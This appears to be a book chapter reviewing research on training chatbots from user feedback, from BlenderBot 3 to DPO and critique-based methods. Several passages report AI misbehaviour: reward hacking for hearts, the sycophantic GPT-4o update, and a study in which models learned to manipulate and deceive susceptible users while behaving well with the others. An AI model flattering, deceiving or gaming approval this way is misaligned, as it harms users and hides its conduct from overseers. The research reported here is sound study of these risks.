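Meta, formerly Facebook, opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 175-billion-parameter model that could search the internet and remember earlier parts of a conversation. Its many training datasets included the module feedback from the paid experiment. Users could give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they could choose a reason from a menu, and the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, much as the self-feeding chatbot had.

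Hearing (2022) reported in the *Fortune* article *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that within days the bot had repeated Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Meta AI (2022) replied that such demonstrations were necessary for building robust systems, and that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's messages as inappropriate.

The site eventually produced 353,000 conversations that users agreed to share, with more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed the 227,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. About 31% of users rated at least one message, but they rated only about 4% of the bot's messages. That is far less feedback than the self-feeding chatbot got from its paid partners.

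To check how reliable the ratings were, Xu and colleagues asked three paid workers to judge each of several thousand messages. The majority of workers considered 82.5% of the unrated bot messages good, compared with 89.7% of those with a thumbs up, so a thumbs up added little information. A thumbs down was more informative, but workers still approved of 38% of the messages that users had flagged as off topic and 53% of those flagged as nonsensical or incorrect. Some of these disagreements may be the workers' mistakes, since users know better what their own questions meant.

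Workers judged 66% of users' messages good, compared with 83% of the bot's. In about a quarter of the conversations, a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of messages, and only 46% of users' messages in those conversations were good. A program that imitated its partners, as in LIGHT, would have learned from the bad messages as well as the good ones. When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version of the bot this way, its share of good replies fell from 83% to 79%, according to their reward model.

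### Helpers and trolls

Some users also give false feedback on purpose. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) simulated this with a classifier that learns from users' labels which messages are safe and which are offensive. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. When all the users were honest, the classifier made errors on 4% of a balanced test set. When half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, the error rate rose to 31%.

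Ju and colleagues used contradictions between labels to find false ones. They split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They repeated this for every part and removed each label that differed from the prediction, which reduced the error rate to 19%. The method worked better when they also filtered by user. They first discarded everything from users whose labels differed from the predictions too often, then removed the remaining suspicious labels one by one. This reduced the error rate to 12%, close to the 8% that the classifier would reach with exactly the false labels removed. With no trolls in the data, this filter lowered accuracy by about one point.

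The best filter for ordinary trolls failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only offensive messages without obvious swear words and mark them all as safe. The error rate was 28% with that filter and 21% without one. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the model had only the trolls' labels to learn from.

These trolls were simulated, and it is pessimistic to assume that half of all users are trolls. A test on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3 also found that a user's record helps identify bad messages, but it concerned the quality of what people wrote, not the honesty of their ratings. The real ratings seem to have been less hostile than in the simulation. Even in the conversations with many flagged messages, paid workers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked. When Xu and colleagues removed unreliable users from the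 BlenderBot 3 ratings, their reward model's accuracy rose only from 80.7% to 82.0%.

### What the public's ratings added

A reward model trained on some 23,000 judgements from paid workers was 88.8% accurate, compared with 80.7% for one trained on 94,000 ratings from users. Adding the filtered user ratings to the paid ones raised accuracy only to 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the paid labels, because paid workers also supplied the correct answers for the test. Still, it is some of the best evidence for hiring labellers, as OpenAI did, even when a company already receives free feedback.

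Xu and colleagues then tried several ways of using the conversations to improve the three-billion-parameter bot. They used the Cringe loss to learn from bad replies. For each word of a bad reply, it samples an alternative from the model's most likely words and trains the model to give that alternative a higher probability than the original word. The first column of results gives the share of replies that the reward model classified as good, and the second gives the word overlap with replies written by experts.

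| Added to the training data | Judged good | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original bot) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Users' messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All the bot's own messages | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Bot messages that users rated, good and bad | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Bot messages the reward model judged good | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Bot messages the reward model judged good or bad | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round on new replies | 94.5% | 17.8 |

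Training directly on users' ratings helped little, probably because users rated so few messages. The reward model could label all of the bot's messages, and it made the bot's own replies useful as training targets, which the self-feeding chatbot's classifier could not do. The first column exaggerates the benefit because the same reward model selected the training data and scored the result. But people also preferred the final system, BlenderBot 3x, and judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

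Weston is also an author of this paper. Seven years after his first experiments with textual feedback, the group was learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, menu choices and labels from paid annotators through a reward model. It had also collected users' written comments but did not use them in this study.

### From choosing replies to maximising approval

So far, a reply has counted as good if a paid judge approved of it. Companies can also train a model to get favourable reactions from users. These reactions are free and plentiful, but people react well to some things that are bad for them or irrelevant.

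Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested some of these reactions with the BlenderBot 3 conversations. They trained classifiers to predict what a user would do after a reply, generated 20 candidate replies with the bot, and picked the highest-scoring one. Paid workers compared the chosen replies with the original bot's, and the researchers used a language model to check for undesirable traits.

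Workers judged the bot no better when it chose replies that people were likely to answer. Choosing replies this way raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, perhaps because a provoked user is more likely to write back. When the classifier was used to choose replies likely to draw a joyful answer of at least five words, controversial replies fell to 8.5%, and workers preferred the new replies to the old ones by 9.5 percentage points. Workers most liked the replies chosen to draw an answer of at least 20 words, preferring them by 12 points, but these replies were also more often unfriendly.

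Pang and colleagues did not retrain the bot, which limited how far its behaviour could change. Picking the best of 20 candidates can make any reply at most 20 times as frequent, so one that the bot would write once in 1,000 attempts can appear at most once in 50. A policy trained to raise a score has no such fixed limit.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used feedback from users of Meta's AI assistant, who put a heart on about one in 1,000 messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it, together with reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter language model. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on the heart reward model increased hearts by 9.7%. A larger weight increased them by 28%, or about three more hearts per 10,000 messages at the usual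 rate.

The new models wrote in a more "positive and bubbly" tone. Their scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell most in the model with the larger weight. The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom put hearts on them. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to end its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to close a conversation warmly, so the model had probably learned to say goodbye in order to get hearts.

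Before this training, the reward model had looked very reliable. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the assistant, but none of those versions had been trained to get hearts. A score can be excellent for comparing models that weren't trained on it and still be a poor training target, as Stiennon and colleagues had found with summaries.

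In each training step, Han and colleagues' model wrote four replies and learned from the best one. A single step is a form of data selection, close to what Xu and colleagues did in 2022, but repeating it amounts to optimisation. If the model imitated the selected replies perfectly, a favoured phrase could become up to four times as common after one round and up to 1,024 times as common after five. A phrase that once ended one message in 10,000 could then end about one in ten. Han and colleagues used a drift penalty to slow this growth.

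An error in the measure of approval does more damage the more often a model writes new replies, has them scored and learns from the highest-scoring ones. The self-feeding chatbot was much further from optimising for approval than reward-model RLHF is, because it learned to imitate only human messages. BlenderBot 3x falls between the two because it trained on its own replies, but for only two rounds.

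Some users are also easier to exploit than others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users who were susceptible to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A company checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that the training method can produce this behaviour, but not how common it would be in a real product.

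### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter people, agree with their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt two days later to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with changes involving the model's memory of users and more recent data, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also writes that user feedback can favour agreeable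 answers. Because several changes were made together and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the reward based on user ratings.

OpenAI's case shows more clearly how such a problem can get through testing. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the model did well on the standard tests, which did not measure sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. A model trained to earn thumbs up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to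 test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

Flattery may also have sources other than approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open language models, using three tests. After learning to imitate example answers, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training increased the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

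These models learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers rather than from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a live product, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's account. But it weakens the idea that a developer can avoid sycophancy by using approval only to select examples. Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data that most strongly activated each model's internal representation of sycophancy. In all three models, the four datasets with the strongest activation were collections of answers to imitate.

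## Training on answers rewritten from a user's complaint

The self-feeding chatbot could recognise a complaint such as "that's not what i asked", but it had to ask the person for a better reply. A large language model can read the question, its own answer and the complaint, and write a new answer. Developers can then train the model to give that answer the first time.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) describe an early version of this method in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. They wrote feedback on 100 summaries of Reddit posts, had InstructGPT write 20 revisions of each summary, and kept the revision most similar to the feedback. A GPT-3 model trained on these revisions wrote summaries that judges preferred to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time. The figure was 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries, with margins of error of about five points. Only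 the largest models could use feedback reliably. When told to remove certain offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right in 38.5% of cases, while a version with about 6.7 billion parameters did so in 8.7%. Scheurer and colleagues note that Weston, Li and Hancock had used feedback to rank outputs, not to generate them.

When paid annotators wrote the feedback, a hundred pieces were no longer enough. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues collected 5,000 for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), and the trained model beat a stronger set of human summaries 31.3% of the time. The same annotators also compared pairs of summaries, which makes the study a rare test of written feedback against comparisons. Using a reward model trained on the comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries worked better than training on the revisions,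 and combining the two methods raised the win rate to 50.8%. The test was uneven, however, because the reward-model method required generating 64 candidates for every summary and used a different starting model.

The model's revisions also improved on the original summaries without any feedback. Judges preferred the revisions 59.4% of the time when the model was told only to improve its work, and 63.9% of the time when it was also given the feedback. A fair test of learning from complaints therefore needs a comparison with rewrites made without them.

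### Rewriting answers for ChatGPT users

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues, including Weston, applied the idea to WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. They used GPT-4o to classify the users' messages and found that 26.51% made a request again with some feedback on the previous answer. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, so a method that learned only from approval would have little data to learn from.

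The 26.51% includes messages that are feedback only in a loose sense, so it is not a rate of complaints. In one example, a user asks for 20 more summer-camp themes and adds "make them creative". In another, a user who had asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world then asks how its social classes saw the custom.

For each such message, the researchers had Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, revise the previous answer. They instructed it not to mention the feedback, not to make the answer much longer unless the user wanted that, and to stay safe even if the user suggested otherwise. They then paired each revision with the original answer for training and marked the revision as better.

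Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama reconstruct the original answers. A user's complaint that ChatGPT's essay was too short may therefore be used to correct a Llama essay that was already long enough.

### Direct preference optimisation

Jin and colleagues trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does the work of a reward model and a policy with one network. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, $\pi_{\text{opt}} \propto \rho\, e^{r/\beta}$, where $\rho$ is the starting model. Solving this for the reward gives

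$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Any policy can therefore serve as its own reward model. An answer's score is high if the policy has become more likely to give it than the starting model was. DPO puts these scores into the loss that RLHF uses for comparisons. The last term cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt, which leaves

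$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\rho(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\rho(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the revision and $y^-$ is the original. In Jin and colleagues' version, $x$ also includes a persona, which is a short summary of the user's preferences that a language model wrote from earlier conversations.

Before training, both ratios are 1, the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training makes the revision 1,000 times as likely as before and the original a thousandth as likely. The difference is then $0.1 \times 2 \ln 1000$, or about 1.4, and the loss falls to 0.22. A 200-word answer becomes 1,000 times as likely if the probability of each word rises by an average of only 3.5%.

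DPO also makes use of the bad answer, and Jin and colleagues found that it worked better than supervised training on the revisions alone.

### How much the users' feedback added

Jin and colleagues tested the models on later conversations with 100 WildChat users, where a language model judged whether each user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two general instruction-following tests also judged by language models. The table gives win rates in per cent for the WildChat test and AlpacaEval, with the AlpacaEval figures corrected for length, and scores out of 100 for Arena-Hard.

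| Training | WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites that ignore the feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Most of the improvement came from having Llama answer the request again without seeing its earlier answer or the user's reaction. This step alone, shown in the second row, produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained on WildChat users. On the two general tests, the feedback added about one point or less. The feedback helped more with matching individual tastes. With the persona in the prompt, the judge found the feedback-trained model suited the user better than ChatGPT in 62.5% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the model trained on rewrites that ignored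 the feedback.

Ten people also compared the models and preferred the feedback-trained one to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. Jin and colleagues report no such figure for the rewrites that ignored the feedback.

The last row shows a separate method, used for requests that received no feedback. Llama writes 64 answers, an existing reward model scores them given the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a DPO pair. This produced the paper's most prominent result, 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. But the same procedure without personas reached 77.0%, so the score is much stronger evidence for the reward model than for learning from conversations.

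The rewrites also depended on a reward model. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the model scored below the original answer, then removed pairs whose rejected answer was short or scored very low, or whose two scores were far apart. These filters raised the gain from 2.5 to 23.4 points on WildChat users and from 3.3 to 17.7 on the general tests. The two filtered figures differ slightly from the main results, but the difference is far too small to explain the improvement. Some of the discarded material came from users who were careless or contradicted themselves, and some may have come from the mismatch between complaints about ChatGPT and answers by Llama.

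For mathematics, the researchers had no real conversations, so they simulated the users. They used 10,000 wrong solutions in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong, and a script turned the first error in each into a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." After training on revisions of these solutions, Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Two of the four cover science and general knowledge, so the gain was not limited to mathematics. People who ask for help with a problem can rarely identify the first wrong step, though Jin and colleagues call this kind of feedback realistic. In this experiment they did not test rewrites made without the comments, so it is unknown how much the comments contributed.

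### Reinforcing the second attempt

Jin and colleagues collected their rewrites before training, while Song and colleagues had the model make new attempts throughout training. Llama 3.1 tries a problem, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 writes a critique, and Llama tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts usually did little to improve the first attempt, which is the only one a user sees if nobody writes a critique.

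Their self-distillation method trains the model to produce its second attempt in response to the original problem alone. Let $x_0$ be the problem, $y_0$ the first attempt and $y_1$ the attempt made after reading the critique. The weights change in the direction

$$\left(R(y_1) - \bar{R}_0\right) \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of several first attempts. This is REINFORCE with an unusual baseline. Suppose two of eight first attempts at a puzzle are right, and all eight second attempts are. With the average of the second attempts as the baseline, every difference would be $1 - 1 = 0$, and the model would learn nothing from eight correct solutions. With the average of the first attempts, each solution gets a weight of 0.75.

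Strictly, the update should also correct for $y_1$ having come from a model that had read the critique. Song and colleagues found that this correction made training unstable and left it out.

Their other method, feedback modelling, trains Llama to predict Qwen's critique. The table compares the two methods with reinforcement learning on rewards alone (GRPO) and with GRPO on both attempts. All scores are for first attempts. Writing scores are out of 10, and the others are percentages.

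| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
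| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

AIME has 30 problems, so three percentage points is about one problem. Song and colleagues also trained on a second set of mathematics problems. After that training, feedback modelling scored 63.6% on MATH500, compared with 55.8% for GRPO.

Some of the critiques contained the answer. In one published example from Shortest Path, a task that requires finding a route through a grid, Llama answered that no route existed. Qwen's critique listed every square of a valid route, so Llama only had to translate the squares into moves. This is close to Weston's "No, the answer is kitchen", and Qwen has about 30 times as many parameters as Llama. Part of Llama's improvement may therefore come from Qwen's ability to solve the puzzles.

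### Feedback modelling and forward prediction

Feedback modelling is the closest modern relative of Weston's forward prediction (FP). In both, the loss is low if the network gives a high probability to what the teacher actually wrote:

$$L_{FP} = -\log P(\bar{x} \mid x, c, a), \qquad L_{FM} = -\sum_t \log \pi(f_t \mid x, y, f_{<t})$$

On the left, $\bar{x}$ is the teacher's reply to answer $a$, given question $x$ and story $c$. On the right, $f_t$ is word $t$ of the critique of answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $f_{<t}$ stands for the words before it.

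| | Forward prediction (2016) | Feedback modelling (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer enters as | A learned marker on one of the candidates | Text in a prompt that asks for a critique |
| The prediction is | A choice among possible replies | A critique written word by word |
| Feedback comes from | A script, or paid workers | A larger language model |
| Link to answering | The reply prediction uses the answer probabilities directly | The same weights write answers and critiques |
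| Rewards | Optional | Always used as well |
| After training | The prediction layers are removed | The model can still write critiques |

The most important difference is how closely learning from feedback is tied to answering. Weston's network could predict the teacher's reply only through the probability it gave to the learner's answer, so better predictions usually required better answers. Llama processes the answer as ordinary text, so it could in principle become good at finding mistakes while still making them.

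Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict critiques improves answers because it changes the model's internal representation of the problem, which the model also uses to write answers. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, a model trained on rewards needs roughly 100 attempts to get a reliable signal, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique to predict. Their proofs concern a simplified model that learns from a fixed set of attempts, so they make the explanation plausible but don't establish it for Llama.

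Song and colleagues always combine feedback modelling with rewards. They maximise $J - \lambda L_{FM}$, where $J$ is the expected reward and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the critiques. Their results therefore do not show whether a language model could learn to solve problems from critiques alone, as Weston's network learned to say where Mary was without rewards.

The trained model can also criticise and revise its own answers when no other critic is available. This raised accuracy further, mostly in the first few rounds.

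The paper cites Weston's 2016 paper and *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, and uses the term "forward prediction" for them. It presents combining forward prediction with reinforcement learning as its own contribution, although the 2016 learner had already combined forward prediction with reward-based imitation. Jin and colleagues cite only one of the four FAIR papers, the one on the self-feeding chatbot.

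### Comparing each word with and without the complaint

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the answer the user complained about instead of a rewritten one. Their method checks which words in that answer the model would have avoided if it had known the user's reply.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The program now calculates the probability of every token of that answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with the user's reply added to the prompt as a "future user message". The difference between the logarithms is the token's training signal:

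$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's follow-up, and $y_i$ is token $i$ of the answer. In an invented example, "YES" has a probability of 0.7 with or without $o$, so its signal is 0. The probability of the comma after it falls from 0.6 to 0.03 when $o$ is included, because a model given the complaint would stop after "YES". The comma's signal is then $\ln(0.03/0.6) = \ln 0.05$, or about −3. Training makes the comma less likely after such a question and doesn't push the probability of "YES" up or down.

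A reward for the whole answer would penalise the correct "YES" along with the unwanted explanation. A written revision avoids that, but it may also change parts of the answer nobody objected to. This method needs no second answer, and irrelevant messages have little effect on it. When a user who had asked for an email followed up with "What is 27*4?", the signals were close to zero throughout.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, the signal equals the user's hidden reward for the answer minus a normalising term. This doesn't prove that training increases the reward, because the normalising term also depends on the answer. If an answer made every follow-up equally worse for the user, the reward and the normalising term would fall by the same amount, and the signal would stay the same.

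The experiments are better evidence. The researchers trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, either selected because they contained feedback or drawn at random. The results are for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
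| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small, and the paper gives no error margins for them. A four-billion-parameter version improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 in mathematics and coding. Two versions of another open model, Olmo 3, gained at most 1.8 points on any test. When the researchers instead trained the smaller Qwen3 to imitate the logged ChatGPT answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so copying ChatGPT does not explain the improvement. They did not pair the answers with follow-ups from other conversations, which would have shown how much the gains depend on the content of the complaint.

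The method adapted much faster to individual users, but language models simulated those users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual and simple answers, the four-billion-parameter model beat its original version more than 85% of the time, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new preference. The simulated users responded to every answer and commented only on the preference being tested, and the language model that simulated them judged the results. This made the task easier than it would be with people.

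A model can also generalize too broadly from a complaint. A user who wants one explanation to use a kitchen analogy does not want one in every later answer. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model split a message into corrections that any good answer would need, preferences that suit only some situations, and irrelevant remarks. Corrections change the model's default behaviour, while a separate component learns when a preference applies. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), the model keeps an explicit list of guesses about the user's preferences, which is available to it whether or not it is given the follow-up message.

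### Reward models, simulated feedback and live users

The methods differ in how much they still need besides the complaint itself.

| | Jin and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Kleine Buening and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the feedback | ChatGPT users, and a script in mathematics | A larger language model | ChatGPT users, and language models in the tests of personalisation |
| Source of rewards | A reward model, for filtering and ranking | Checks of the answer, or a judge model's score | None |
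| Selection of data | Essential | No screening of critiques | Helpful, but not essential |
| Training on live users | No | No | No |

Only Kleine Buening and colleagues learned from real users' words without any reward, and their improvements on general benchmarks were the smallest. The comparison is rough because they started with a stronger model and didn't use a reward model to select good examples. But the result is consistent with Jin and colleagues' results, where a reward model contributed much more to general benchmark scores than users' feedback did.

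None of the three teams continuously trained a deployed model on feedback from its users. Jin and colleagues used fixed data and left an online version to future work. Song and colleagues trained their model on critiques of its fresh attempts, but a machine wrote the critiques. Kleine Buening and colleagues updated their model as conversations went on, but only with simulated users. They warn that their method cannot distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

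*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes software for this kind of continuous training. A personal agent sends its conversations to a server, which uses the user's next message to judge each action and extract any advice on how to improve it. Training runs separately, so the agent can keep answering while a new version is trained.
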